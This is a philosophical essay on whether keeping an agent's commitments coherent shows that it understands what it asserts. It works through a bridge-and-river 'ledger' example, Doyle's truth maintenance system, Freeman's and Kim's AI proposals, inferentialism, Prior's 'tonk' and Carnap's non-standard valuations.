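# Does coherence among an agent's commitments show that it understands what it asserts?

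## The question and the terms it uses

A speaker who asserts something becomes answerable for it. Others may ask for reasons, and a speaker who has none ought to take the claim back. Building on this idea, some philosophers and, more recently, some designers of AI systems hold that an agent understands what it asserts if it treats its assertions as commitments, keeps them coherent, revises them when they conflict and can trace each one to its justification. The question is whether coherence among an agent's commitments does show that it understands what it asserts.

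The question matters partly because fluent talk doesn't settle whether a speaker understands what it says. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to test machines by open conversation, and for decades no machine came close to passing. Now people disagree about actual cases. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three positions on large language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more of it. Some people think that these models have passed Turing's test and infer that they show signs of thinking. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they have passed. Two people can therefore read the same transcript, agree that it is fluent, and disagree about whether the machine understood it.

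One response is to look beyond a speaker's fluency to how it manages what it has already said. In the preprint *From Computation to Coherence*, Freeman (2025) complains that current AI systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude, produce fluent output but have no mechanism for tracking their commitments or resolving contradictions among them. Freeman proposes a machine that does both, in the hope that it might understand where the others only simulate understanding.

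### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

A commitment is a claim an agent is answerable for because it has asserted that claim or something that implies it. A speaker who asserts that all the shops are shut is committed to the claim that the baker's is shut, even if she never thought of the baker's. An agent therefore has more commitments than it has made assertions. On related grounds, Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that acquiring a commitment is not enough for asserting, and that the speaker must acquire it by explicitly presenting a proposition as true.

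Philosophers disagree about what being answerable for an assertion involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, Michael Rescorla thinks that no rule governs making an assertion. Rules apply only afterwards, when a speaker who is challenged must defend the claim or retract it. John MacFarlane accepts a rule for making assertions, which is to assert only what is true, and adds a duty to retract whatever turns out to be untrue.

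Entitlement is the standing to make a claim. A speaker gains it by having a good reason and loses it when someone successfully challenges the claim. Someone who guesses is committed to the claim without being entitled to it. Philosophers disagree about how good the reason must be. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert only what one knows. Critics respond with the case of a person who glances at a café clock, sees 4.35 and tells a friend the time. The clock stopped days ago, but it happens to be 4.35. She does not know the time, yet her answer seems proper. Under the definition used here, she is entitled to her claim because she had a good reason for it, and she would have been entitled to it even if the clock had been wrong.

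Nor does entitlement need belief. Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher, a convinced creationist, who recognises where the evidence points and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has reasons for the claim and must answer for it, though she does not believe it. This makes the vocabulary convenient for machines, since one can describe how a program keeps track of claims and reasons without first deciding whether it believes anything. (Whether anyone can hold a program answerable, in the full sense, is a further matter.)

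Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), the philosopher Robert Brandom defines understanding an utterance as knowing what commitment the speaker has undertaken, what would entitle someone to it, and what is incompatible with it.

### The ledger

Consider a small program, the ledger, which stores claims about a river and a bridge.

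1. "The river is above four metres." An operator typed this in.
2. "If the river is above four metres, the bridge is closed." The operator typed this in too.
3. "The bridge is closed." The ledger derived this from 1 and 2 by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A then B" and A to B.

The ledger also keeps a justification record for each claim, which lists the commitments the claim came from and the rule used to derive it. The record for claim 3 is "1, 2, modus ponens". The records for claims 1 and 2 contain only the fact that those claims came from outside.

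The operator then enters a fourth claim: (4) "The bus crosses the bridge today." Claims 3 and 4 conflict, but not because of their logical form. The ledger can detect the conflict only because its designer also stored the rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge, and because it treats claim 3 as covering the whole day. Brandom calls such relations material. They depend on what the words "closed" and "crosses" mean, and speakers respect them before they have any logical vocabulary to state them.

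Deleting claim 3 alone does not resolve the conflict, because claims 1 and 2 imply it and so still commit the ledger to it. If the designer's rule stays, rejecting 4, withdrawing 1 and 3, or withdrawing 2 and 3 would resolve the conflict. The justification record narrows the options to these three but does not show which to choose. The operator may have misread the gauge, or the bus company may not have heard about the flood.

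### Three strengths of coherence

In its weakest sense, "coherence" means consistency, the absence of conflict among an agent's commitments. Consistency is easy to achieve. An empty ledger is consistent, and so is one that holds claim 1 and the date of the Battle of Hastings.

A stronger demand is that the agent accept what follows from its claims. Suppose the ledger held claims 1 and 2 but returned "no information" when the operator asked about the bridge. Its stored claims would be consistent, but it would fail this demand. No agent can write out every consequence of its claims, because a single claim has infinitely many. Claim 1, for example, implies that the river is above four metres or the bus is red, and any other statement could replace the one about the bus. The workable version requires the agent to accept a consequence only when the question comes up and the agent can derive it.

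The strongest demand is mutual support. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, distinguishes a merely consistent body of truths from a coherent one, in which inferences link the truths to one another. These links might allow a language model to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. In the ledger so far, support runs only from 1 and 2 to 3. If a road crew independently reports that the bridge is closed, that report supports 3 and, given 2, also makes it somewhat more likely that the river is high, so the claims begin to support one another.

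From here on, "coherence requirement" means a rule that an agent's commitments must be consistent, support one another and be revised when they conflict.

### Understanding an assertion

An agent understands an assertion, in the sense used here, if it grasps what its own sentence means. This is a modest achievement that is easy to confuse with more demanding ones.

*Understanding a Communicated Thought*, by Carter, Gordon and Grodniewicz, gives the example of two people who read that Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. One is the mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, and the other is a fourteen-year-old with no interest in mathematics. Both are competent in English and would agree on what the sentence states. Tao understands the proposition much more richly because he grasps how its parts connect with each other and with the rest of geometric topology. The fourteen-year-old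 has linguistic understanding. When people ask whether a machine understands its own output, they are doubting that it has this more basic kind of understanding, not asking whether it understands as much as Tao.

Understanding an assertion also differs from knowing that it is true, and each can occur without the other. If the river gauge has jammed, the operator who types claim 1 is wrong about the river but understands what she has typed. If a trustworthy friend tells you that a certain Hungarian sentence is true, you know that it is true but may have no idea what it means.

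Understanding a subject, such as thermodynamics, is also different from understanding a sentence about it. A student can grasp the sentence "the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease" and be unable to work out what follows for a steam engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several writers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, who take coherence relations to be what a person grasps when she understands a subject. Kvanvig separates such understanding from knowledge. In a case that Carter and colleagues retell, a student learns about the Comanche from a book whose errors a printing glitch happened to correct. Her beliefs are true by luck, so she lacks knowledge, but Kvanvig thinks she still understands the history.

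None of this carries over to single assertions without further argument. The fourteen-year-old has hardly any of the connections that make up Tao's grasp of topology, yet he reads the sentence without difficulty. A philosopher who wants to explain even this by coherence must say which connections he needs. The philosopher also cannot set theories of meaning aside. Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an influential school whose members take questions about meaning to be questions about understanding. On their view, an account of what gives a sentence its meaning is already an account of what a speaker grasps.

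The last term to distinguish is intentionality, which has little to do with intending. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain it as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, such as phlogiston, which is one reason philosophers find the relation hard to analyse. Aboutness is not enough for understanding, since a guidebook is about Paris but does not understand anything.

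The guidebook's aboutness is derived, because the guidebook is about something only because people wrote it and read it in a certain way. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument against machine understanding, holds that minds have original intentionality and that words get their aboutness from minds. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the contrast with an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with a question-answering system in place of the index. Naive users might think they had met another mind, but on the usual view the computer is still a tool, and its answers are about the world only because of its users. Dennett and Haugeland find this theme persuasive but add that it "is not really an argument". They think the most promising approach is to deny that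 even human mental states have original intentionality.

The ledger is nearly the same as this encyclopedia, with a conflict checker added. Its word "river" is about the river at least in the derived sense, because the operator uses it that way. Much of the disagreement over coherence depends on whether the conflict checker or the justification record adds anything to that.

### Three readings of "establish"

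Someone who claims that coherence establishes understanding may have any of three things in mind. Coherence may be sufficient, so that every coherent agent understands. It may be necessary, so that no agent understands without it. Or it may be evidence, so that finding coherence in an agent ought to raise one's confidence that the agent understands. Writing C for coherence and U for understanding, the evidential claim is that

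P(U | C) > P(U),

which, as long as neither U nor C is certain or impossible, holds exactly when P(C | U) > P(C | not U). In words, coherence has to be more likely in an agent that understands than in one that does not.

The constitutive claim, that understanding consists in coherence, is stronger than the claim that coherence is sufficient for understanding. It implies that coherence is both sufficient and necessary, so a single clear case of coherence without understanding, or of understanding without coherence, would refute it. A similar distinction arises in debate about the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use the name for behavioural conditions that are allegedly logically sufficient for a mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing held that success in the game suffices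 for thinking but that failure proves nothing, since an intelligent machine might play badly. His test was therefore not a definition of thinking.

The ledger example shows how the three readings differ. Suppose somebody proves that the ledger understands nothing, even though it is in good order. Sufficiency is then false, but the proof doesn't settle whether consistency is necessary for understanding. Now consider a commuter who believes that the bridge is closed and also that the bus will cross it today, and who has not yet put the two together. If she understands both sentences, as one would ordinarily assume, then full consistency is not necessary for understanding, but her case doesn't settle whether the ledger understands anything.

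On the evidential reading, coherence can be evidence of understanding even if some coherent agents understand nothing and some muddled ones understand a good deal. The ledger's coherence isn't evidence either way, because its designer programmed it to detect conflicts and one would expect it to be coherent whether or not it understands. But a child who objects that the bus cannot cross if the bridge is closed has no list of conflicts to consult, so her objection may well be evidence that she understands both claims.

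This independence has one exception. If coherence were sufficient for understanding, it would also be evidence of understanding, at least for anyone not already certain whether the agent understands. If coherence were shown only to be necessary, it would be evidence only if some agents without understanding were incoherent. A negative answer would not settle whether coherence is evidence.

The strength of coherence also matters. Mere consistency is the easiest kind to defend as necessary for understanding, but it cannot be sufficient, because even an empty set of commitments is consistent. Mutual support across a large body of claims is more plausible as a sufficient condition, but treating it as necessary would imply that a great many people do not understand what they assert.

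### The argument for sufficiency

The case for sufficiency fits in two premises and a conclusion.

P1. To understand a claim is to be able to justify it, apply it and revise it.

P2. An agent that keeps its commitments coherent and maintains a justification record can justify, apply and revise the claims it asserts.

C. Therefore an agent that keeps its commitments coherent and maintains a justification record understands the claims it asserts.

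P1 is close to the older idea that to understand is to be answerable for one's assertions, which means supporting them when challenged and revising them when they can no longer be defended. Freeman traces this idea to Brandom and Charles Sanders Peirce. Brandom's three conditions are also close to P1, but they concern what a person knows about an utterance, while P1 concerns what an agent can do with a claim.

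The ledger can serve as the model for P2. When the operator asks why the bridge is closed, the ledger justifies the claim by returning claims 1 and 2 and the rule that connects them. When she enters that an ambulance must reach the far bank, the ledger applies the claim by deriving that the ambulance cannot use the bridge. When claim 4 arrives, the ledger finds the conflict, follows the record back to the claims involved and withdraws one side. Freeman would ask for more, because the condition in the preprint also requires the system to maintain, and be able to modify, the standards by which it judges its claims, and the ledger's rules are fixed. A designer could store those rules as further entries, each with its own justification, and open them to revision in the same way.

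The argument is valid. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to name an ability in P1 that such an agent lacks, or say what understanding a claim involves besides justifying, applying and revising it.

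## Machines that enforce coherence and record their justifications

Programs that fit much of P2's description have existed since the 1970s. If the argument for sufficiency is sound, some of them may have understood the claims they stored, so how they worked deserves a close look.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1992) looks back on a program he published in 1979 as a "truth maintenance system". By 1992 he preferred the term "reason maintenance", which he had earlier called "a less deceptive name" (Doyle 1983). The program assists a larger program, the reasoner, by working out which of the conclusions the reasoner has drawn still stand when something changes.

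The assistant handles nodes and justifications. A node stands for a piece of information, such as a claim, and is labeled IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT otherwise. A claim and its negation can both be OUT, so OUT does not mean false. A justification has the form (I, O, c). If every node in list I is IN and every node in list O is OUT, node c must be IN. When both lists are empty, c is a premise. When only O has entries, c is an assumption, which the system accepts as long as the nodes in O stay OUT.

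A labelling is legal if it satisfies every justification and each IN node has a noncircular argument behind it. Two claims that support only each other therefore stay OUT. There can be more than one legal labelling, as when the system may accept A while B is OUT, and B while A is OUT. The system then tries to choose the labelling that requires the least change. When a justification disappears, the system follows the dependencies forward. A node goes OUT if it has no working justification left, and otherwise stays IN.

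When the ledger is run on this system, the operator enters claims 1 and 2 as premises, and claim 3 gets the justification ({1, 2}, {}, 3). The operator then enters claim 4, also as a premise. The designer's rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge is encoded as a node marked as a contradiction, which must be IN whenever 3 and 4 both are. This node goes IN and triggers a second procedure, dependency-directed backtracking, which traces the contradiction back through 3 and 4 to claims 1 and 2. Backtracking can retract assumptions but not premises, and this ledger has no assumptions, so the contradiction stays IN.

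The system can revise its claims only if the designer enters some of them as assumptions. Suppose it accepts claim 1 unless the gauge is faulty, and claim 4 unless the timetable is out of date. The backtracker can then retract either claim. If it retracts claim 1, it does so by adding a justification for "The gauge is faulty", based on claims 2 and 4, and the labels change as follows.

| Node | Sentence | Justification | When claim 4 arrives | After backtracking |
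|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is above four metres. | Assumption, unless 5 is IN | IN | OUT |
| 2 | If the river is above four metres, the bridge is closed. | Premise | IN | IN |
| 3 | The bridge is closed. | 1 and 2 | IN | OUT |
| 4 | The bus crosses the bridge today. | Assumption, unless 6 is IN | IN | IN |
| 5 | The gauge is faulty. | None at first, then 2 and 4 | OUT | IN |
| 6 | The timetable is out of date. | None | OUT | OUT |
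| 7 | Contradiction | 3 and 4 | IN | OUT |

The ledger is now orderly and can produce a reason for every claim it still accepts. It also lists the gauge as faulty, although nobody has checked it. If the backtracker had picked claim 4 instead, the ledger would have listed the timetable as out of date, which is the safer guess when a river is in flood.

### Keeping reasons or only keeping coherence

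Doyle's system is the standard example of what writers on belief revision call the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the rival coherence approach, the agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the rest, wherever it came from. When the agent has to give up a belief, it changes as little as possible.

The two approaches give different results when a reason fails. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 1992, first published in 1990) distinguishes adding a belief, revising beliefs because of contrary evidence, and contraction, which is giving up a belief because the reasons for it have turned out to be invalid. Its example of contraction is a malfunctioning instrument. Suppose the operator learns that the gauge has jammed and withdraws claim 1 before anyone has mentioned a bus. In the foundations version, claim 3 goes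 OUT at once. An agent that only preserves coherence may keep claim 3, because claims 2 and 3 are consistent without claim 1. It would then still hold that the bridge is closed, with no record of why.

Gärdenfors answered this by arguing that a ranking of beliefs can replace stored reasons. He ranked them by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. If R is "the river is high" and C is "the bridge is closed", an agent that gives up R keeps C exactly when "R or C" is more entrenched than "R or not C". The first sentence amounts to "the bridge is closed even if the river is low", and the second to "if the river is low, the bridge is open". An agent that believes only a flood would close the bridge will keep the second and give up C, just as the foundations version does.

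He also thought that keeping track of where beliefs come from was far too demanding. Doyle disputed this. If no justification has an O list, updating takes time at worst cubic in the number of beliefs involved, whereas revision by entrenchment can take exponential time even when the ranking never changes. A further objection was that people rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful machine need not resemble a person. That is a fair reply about engineering, but the objection is more serious for anyone who thinks that understanding requires a justification record, since people who forget their reasons presumably still understand what they believe.

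Doyle thought the two approaches were closer than their advocates supposed, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to show that they are mathematically equivalent. If so, the justification record does not give an agent a better kind of belief state, but it has the practical advantage of letting the agent answer when somebody asks why it believes something.

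"Coherence" in this literature can also mean something much weaker than mutual support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant formal theory represents a belief state as a logically closed set, one that contains everything its members imply. Every belief in such a set automatically has support from other members. If the set contains R, it also contains "R or C" and "R or not C", which together imply R. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) offers a proof that this representation is incompatible with four theses commonly associated with coherentism, and suggests that the coherence relevant to justification holds among beliefs the agent has not derived from others. A machine can therefore be coherent in the logician's sense even if its independent claims are unrelated.

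### Freeman's condition

Freeman asks for more than orderly labels. He proposes that a system S has general symbolic intelligence exactly when it meets three conditions:

F(S) ⇔ I(S) ∧ R(S) ∧ N(S)

- I(S), interpretive embedding: the system places its symbols in a context of other commitments and registers how their meaning shifts as new claims come in.
- R(S), reflexive situatedness: the system treats its own past outputs as commitments that it must maintain, revise or withdraw.
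- N(S), internal normativity: the system judges claims by standards that it maintains and can modify, provided that it can justify the modification.

The double arrow makes this a constitutive claim, at least about symbolic intelligence. Freeman deliberately excludes having a body, which he treats as a design choice that may enrich interpretation but isn't part of what intelligence is. He also excludes subjective experience, since he holds that a system can reason without it.

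To show how a machine might meet the condition, he describes a justification graph. Each node is a claim, together with its premises, the norm under which the system accepted it and the time of acceptance. An arrow runs from one claim to another when the first supports the second, and the arrows never form a circle. This is close to the 1979 system, though Freeman does not cite it. One difference is that norms are themselves nodes, so the system can challenge a norm as it would any other claim. (Even here there is a precedent, since Doyle mentions versions of his system in which justifications are nodes.)

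A larger difference is how the machine revises. When claims φ and ψ conflict, it opens two branches, one that keeps φ and retracts ψ, and one that does the reverse. It projects both forward, using its norms to estimate which will stay more coherent. Freeman calls this fork-and-forecast. The machine then adds a node, Rev(φ, ψ), which records the resolution and links to both old claims, and it rechecks whatever depended on them.

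Freeman illustrates the difference this makes with two imaginary systems. Both assert that lying is always wrong, and later that lying to prevent harm is justified. S₁ keeps talking fluently and revises nothing. S₂ detects the conflict and adopts the new claim that lying is generally wrong but may be justified to prevent harm. In his terms, S₁ only simulates reasoning, while S₂ participates in it.

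A third imaginary system, S₃, goes through the same dispute, this time with numerical values. Its "symbolic density", a measure of how well the three conditions hold together, starts at 0.7, drops to 0.5 when the contradiction appears and reaches 0.9 after the revision. Freeman stipulated these values and gives no procedure for calculating them from a graph. He built and measured nothing, and he acknowledges that validation must wait for an implementation. The values also do not follow from his general formula for density, D∞ − K/t^α, where D∞ is a ceiling, t counts steps of reasoning, and K and α are positive constants. That expression can only rise with t, so it cannot produce the drop to 0.5 unless K changes partway through.

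The more serious gap concerns I(S), the only one of the three conditions that is about meaning. Freeman says that the graph implements R and enables revision under N, but he makes no such claim for I. His proposed architecture has modules that check support, evaluate norms, detect contradictions, revise, store earlier results and format the output, but none that interprets sentences. He credits S₃ with a "basic interpretation" of its claims, based on context labels such as "moral" or "factual". Somebody has to assign those labels, and a machine cannot learn what lying is from the label "moral". Freeman himself writes that a system with R and N but without I processes its symbols formally and no longer grasps their meaning, and the mechanisms he specifies describe a system of that kind.

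He could reply that a claim's place in the graph *is* its interpretation, because he holds that a symbol's meaning depends on the system's other commitments. But this reply is hard to reconcile with his insistence that I is independent of R and N, and it works only if inferential role is enough to give a sentence its meaning.

The revision step also has a gap. Each branch keeps one claim and discards the other, yet the sentence that S₂ ends up with is on neither branch. Similarly, S₃ prefers the branch that discards "Lying is always wrong", but then asserts that lying is wrong except when it prevents serious harm. Whoever composed that sentence saw that an exception could keep most of the general rule, and added "serious", which appears in neither original claim. Freeman describes how the machine would choose a branch and record the result, but not how it would compose the compromise, which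 is the part of the example that looks most like understanding.

### Kim's loop

*Executable Epistemology* (Kim, 2025) describes a design with more parts, the Structured Cognitive Loop. The loop separates cognition, which draws inferences from evidence, from control, which enforces norms of reasoning. It also includes action, which uses tools to affect the system's surroundings, and a memory that persists from one round to the next. Explicit rules regulate the whole loop. A ledger built this way could read the gauge itself, lower a barrier across the road and later check whether the barrier was still down.

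Kim holds that such a system knows something when it can reconstruct how it reached that conclusion, by citing its evidence, explaining its decisions and revising them after feedback. This view is very close to P1. The empirical support comes from a companion study that compared agents that keep these functions separate with agents that run everything through prompts. Kim reports that the separated design did better on coherence, interpretability and goal fidelity in controlled multi-step tasks.

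Those are useful things to improve, and the last goes beyond good record-keeping. But none of them measures whether the agent understood its own sentences, unless one accepts Kim's proposal to measure intelligence by structural coherence. Even then, the study shows that the design scores well on that measure but leaves open whether the measure is the right one. In places Kim also makes a weaker claim, that the right relations among cognition, action and memory are necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient.

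### Renaming the sentences

In 1976 Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about suggestive names in programs. Calling a procedure UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything, so he recommended trying a meaningless name such as G0034 to see whether the claim still looked convincing. A year later, *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) used the same word when it reported progress in a computer's ability to "understand and reason about its own reasoning faculties".

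McDermott's advice applies to sentences as well as procedures. If we replace the ledger's seven entries with G1 to G7 and keep the justifications, every entry gets the same label as before. G3 rests on G1 and G2. When G4 arrives, G7 goes IN, the backtracker picks G1, G5 acquires a justification, and G1, G3 and G7 go OUT. Modus ponens depends on the structure of claim 2, so the part of the ledger that draws inferences needs "if P then Q" there, with P for claim 1 and Q for claim 3, but it works just as well with those letters. Doyle says that what the nodes mean to the reasoner has no bearing on how his system operates. The same is true of Freeman's graph, provided that someone renames the norms consistently and supplies the conflicts.

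The test does not by itself show that the ledger understands nothing. If a surgeon replaced the pattern of brain activity that goes with each word a woman knows with another pattern that had the same causes and effects, we would expect her to go on understanding English. So a system that works the same after its internal labels are changed may still understand. The test removes the help that a human reader gives without noticing, when she sees "The bridge is closed" on the screen and takes it to be about the bridge. Without the English words, any understanding the ledger has must lie in the pattern of connections, and a school could use the same pattern for a feverish child who is due to play in this afternoon's match.

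### How a machine finds a conflict

The renamed ledger still detects its conflict, but only because G7 was already marked as a contradiction. Doyle says that his system has no access to what its nodes mean, so the reasoner has to mark which of them represent contradictions. A module in Freeman's architecture searches the graph for claims that are jointly inconsistent. It could find them by their form or by their meaning, and either method is a problem for the idea that coherence produces understanding.

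Suppose the machine goes by form. "Lying is always wrong" becomes ∀x(Lx → Wx), and "Lying is sometimes justified" becomes ∃x(Lx ∧ Jx). These are logically consistent, since an act can be both wrong and justified as far as logic is concerned. Someone might well say this of a minister who lies to prevent a war. To derive a contradiction, the machine needs a further premise, ∀x(Jx → ¬Wx), that nothing justified is wrong. Freeman says that the two claims are inconsistent "within the same normative frame", and the premise presumably comes from that frame. If a designer writes it in, the machine will find the conflict. But then the designer has done for "wrong" and "justified" what the ledger's designer did for "closed" and "crosses", and the understanding shown may be entirely the designer's.

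Suppose instead that the machine recognises that the claims conflict because it grasps what each of them means. Then it already understands them, and it uses that understanding to keep them coherent. If a language model is given this job, we can still ask whether the model responds to form or to meaning. Freeman in particular could not rely much on a language model here, because he denies that current models do more than simulate.

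This shows that "can revise" is ambiguous in the argument for sufficiency. P2 is true of the ledger if the phrase includes revising according to a list of conflicts that somebody else drew up, but P1 is plausible only if revising a claim requires seeing for oneself what counts against it. If the phrase has the same sense in both premises, one of them is in doubt.

The best reply is that grasping a claim need not come before grasping what conflicts with it. When a child learns the word "closed", part of learning it is learning to object when someone proposes to drive over a closed bridge. If that is right, a machine that detects conflicts by meaning need not have understood the claims beforehand, because the two abilities may develop together, each improving the other. This fits Brandom's definition of understanding, which includes knowing what a claim is incompatible with.

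The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it counts against the machines described so far because it makes the ability to recognise conflicts central to understanding. Doyle's program and the ledger are given the conflicts, and Freeman names a module for finding them but doesn't explain how it would detect that "wrong" excludes "justified".

Suppose the operator types that an ambulance crossed the closed bridge at noon. A child who hears this can work out that the bridge was closed only to ordinary traffic, and her idea of a closed bridge becomes a little more exact. The ledger detects a conflict with the rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge. If its designer allows, it can drop the rule or reject the report, but its records contain nothing it could use to construct the narrower rule about ordinary traffic. To make use of the reply, a designer would have to build a machine that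 learns for itself which claims conflict and corrects what it has learned when it encounters a case like the ambulance.

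## Whether inferential relations can give a sentence its meaning

Freeman could reply that a claim's place in the justification graph is its interpretation, and one theory of meaning would support him. Inferential role semantics, or inferentialism, holds that a sentence gets its meaning from what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. If that is right, an agent that has mastered these relations has grasped the sentence's meaning, and the argument for sufficiency looks much stronger.

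### What follows from "red"

The theory starts from an idea of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In 1953 he argued that the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good as it stands, without the premise "all apples are fruits", which logicians often treat as left out. He called such inferences material. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give an everyday case. Someone with twenty dollars concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. To make this formally valid, she would have to add that a bookshop exists, that it sells such paperbacks and that she can get there, but people accept the inference without these premises.

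On this view, speakers master inferences in practice before they use logic to state them. Brandom (1999), in *Articulating Reasons*, points out that anyone who calls Leo a lion is already committed to Leo's being a mammal. The sentence "if Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal" lets the speaker state a connection that she could previously only act on. The ledger, by contrast, has a stored rule about closed bridges but no prior mastery of "closed" for the rule to express.

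Brandom uses a parrot to show what inference adds to a mere response. A trainer can teach the parrot to squawk "red" at red things, perhaps as reliably as any person, just as a pigeon can learn to peck a button when it sees red. Brandom holds that neither bird has the concept of red, and that a custom making the squawk the proper response to red things would not change this. A person who calls a cloth red gives a reason for further claims, such as that the cloth is coloured and takes up space, and others can ask for her reasons for calling it red. The parrot's squawk has no such connections to other claims, so Brandom does not count it as verbal.

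MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, illustrates these inferential relations with boysenberries. Someone committed to "boysenberries are red" is also committed to "boysenberries are coloured". Someone entitled to the first claim is also entitled to "boysenberries are edible", unless they hold something that counts against that. The first claim is incompatible with "boysenberries are blue". For Brandom, understanding the claim is practical mastery of such relations.

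The ledger is close to the opposite of the parrot. "The bridge is closed" has consequences in the ledger, but no bridge has ever caused the ledger to do anything.

Brandom starts from inference instead of truth because he thinks a theory of meaning must be grounded in how people use language, and inferring is something people do. MacFarlane replies that asserting is also something people do, and that truth is in some sense the standard for doing it correctly. Donald Davidson built his theory of meaning on truth while agreeing that meaning depends on use. So one can accept that use fixes meaning without accepting that inferential role does. Support for the inferential theory has to come from how well it explains particular words, and it should do best with the words of logic.

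### "And" and "tonk"

In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave each logical word rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. The rules for "and" are as follows:

- Introduction: from A and B together, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A, and from "A and B", infer B.

Someone who follows these rules seems to have learned all there is to learn about "and", without anyone having to point at anything. "And" keeps its meaning even under the renaming that left the ledger's other words with no visible connection to rivers and bridges. Suppose "blip" obeys the same rules. From "A and B" we can infer A and B separately, and from those we can infer "A blip B". The same steps work in reverse. Anything that follows from one sentence therefore follows from the other, and a program that stores "blip" instead of "and" has lost nothing.

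In 1960 Arthur Prior showed that a pair of inference rules does not always give a connective a coherent meaning. He invented the connective "tonk", which takes its introduction rule from "or" and its elimination rule from "and". Together, these rules let one infer any sentence from any other.

- Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
- Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

If a designer adds "tonk" to the ledger, the ledger can reason as follows.

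1. The river is above four metres. (Typed in by the operator.)
2. The river is above four metres tonk the bridge is made of sugar. (From 1, by tonk introduction.)
3. The bridge is made of sugar. (From 2, by tonk elimination.)

Any other sentence could replace the one about sugar. The justification records are in order, since each line cites its source and a rule of the system. Button (2015), in *Knot and Tonk*, remarks that logicians may study languages containing "tonk" but must refuse to add it to the languages they use. Prior concluded that rules cannot by themselves give a word its meaning, because if they could, "tonk" would mean something.

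Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules of inference can give a word its meaning, but only if they fit with the inferences that speakers already accept. New rules may let speakers prove new sentences containing the new word, but must not let them prove anything new in the old vocabulary. "Tonk" fails this test because it lets speakers infer the sentence about the sugar from the sentence about the river, and neither contains "tonk". "And" passes because eliminating it yields only the sentences used to introduce it, so a proof that introduces "and" only to eliminate it could skip both steps.

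Belnap's condition requires rules, rather than claims, to cohere. Whether a pair of rules meets it depends on the rest of the logic. Romero Rodríguez notes that "tonk" proves everything only where consequence is transitive, that is, where steps can be chained together, as in the ledger from 1 to 3. In a logic that forbids such chaining, the same two rules can be harmless. So the meaning of a logical word seems to depend partly on how its rules fit with the others, which gives some support to the view that coherence is necessary for meaning.

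The condition is too strict for ordinary words, though. Suppose the town council introduces the term "flood alert", with the rules that a flood alert is in force whenever the river is above four metres and that the bridge is closed whenever a flood alert is in force. Even without claim 2, the ledger now implies that the bridge is closed whenever the river is above four metres, which is a new result in the old vocabulary. By Belnap's standard the new term is as objectionable as "tonk", yet it may be an excellent addition. Whether it is a good one depends on what happens to the bridge when the river rises, and comparing the ledger's rules with one another won't settle that.

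### What good rules leave open

Even rules that Belnap would accept may not fix the meaning of a logical word. A valuation marks every sentence as either true or false, and it respects an inference unless it marks the premises true and the conclusion false. In 1943, Rudolf Carnap showed that some valuations respect every inference of classical logic but do not follow the usual truth tables.

The inference rules for "and" allow only its normal truth table. The elimination rule excludes any valuation that makes "A and B" true when A or B is false, and the introduction rule excludes any that makes it false when both are true.

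Classical inferences do not fix the usual truth conditions of "or" and "not". Suppose a valuation marks a sentence true exactly when it is a theorem, meaning that it can be proved without premises, and false otherwise. This valuation respects every classical inference. If all the premises are theorems, the conclusion is also a theorem and therefore true. If some premise is not a theorem, that premise is false, so the inference does not have true premises and a false conclusion. But if p is a sentence with no logical structure, such as "the river is high", neither p nor "not p" is a theorem, so both are false, while "p or not p" is a theorem and therefore true.

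| Valuation | p | not p | p or not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with p true | true | false | true |
| Normal, with p false | false | true | true |
| Only theorems are true | false | false | true |
| Every sentence is true | true | true | true |

The last valuation trivially respects every inference because it never marks a conclusion false. Under the theorems-only valuation, "or" has no truth table. If q is another simple sentence, "p or q" is false because it is not a theorem, while "p or not p" is true, even though both parts of each sentence are false. Brîncuș draws attention to Carnap's own remarks on this point in *Provability and Satisfiability*.

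A ban on contradictory commitments excludes the valuation that makes every sentence true, but not the one that makes only theorems true, because that valuation never makes p and "not p" true together. The labels in Doyle's system allow a similar pattern, since p and "not p" can both be OUT while "p or not p" is IN. If someone read IN as true and OUT as false, the labels could meet all the system's requirements and still violate the truth tables for "or" and "not".

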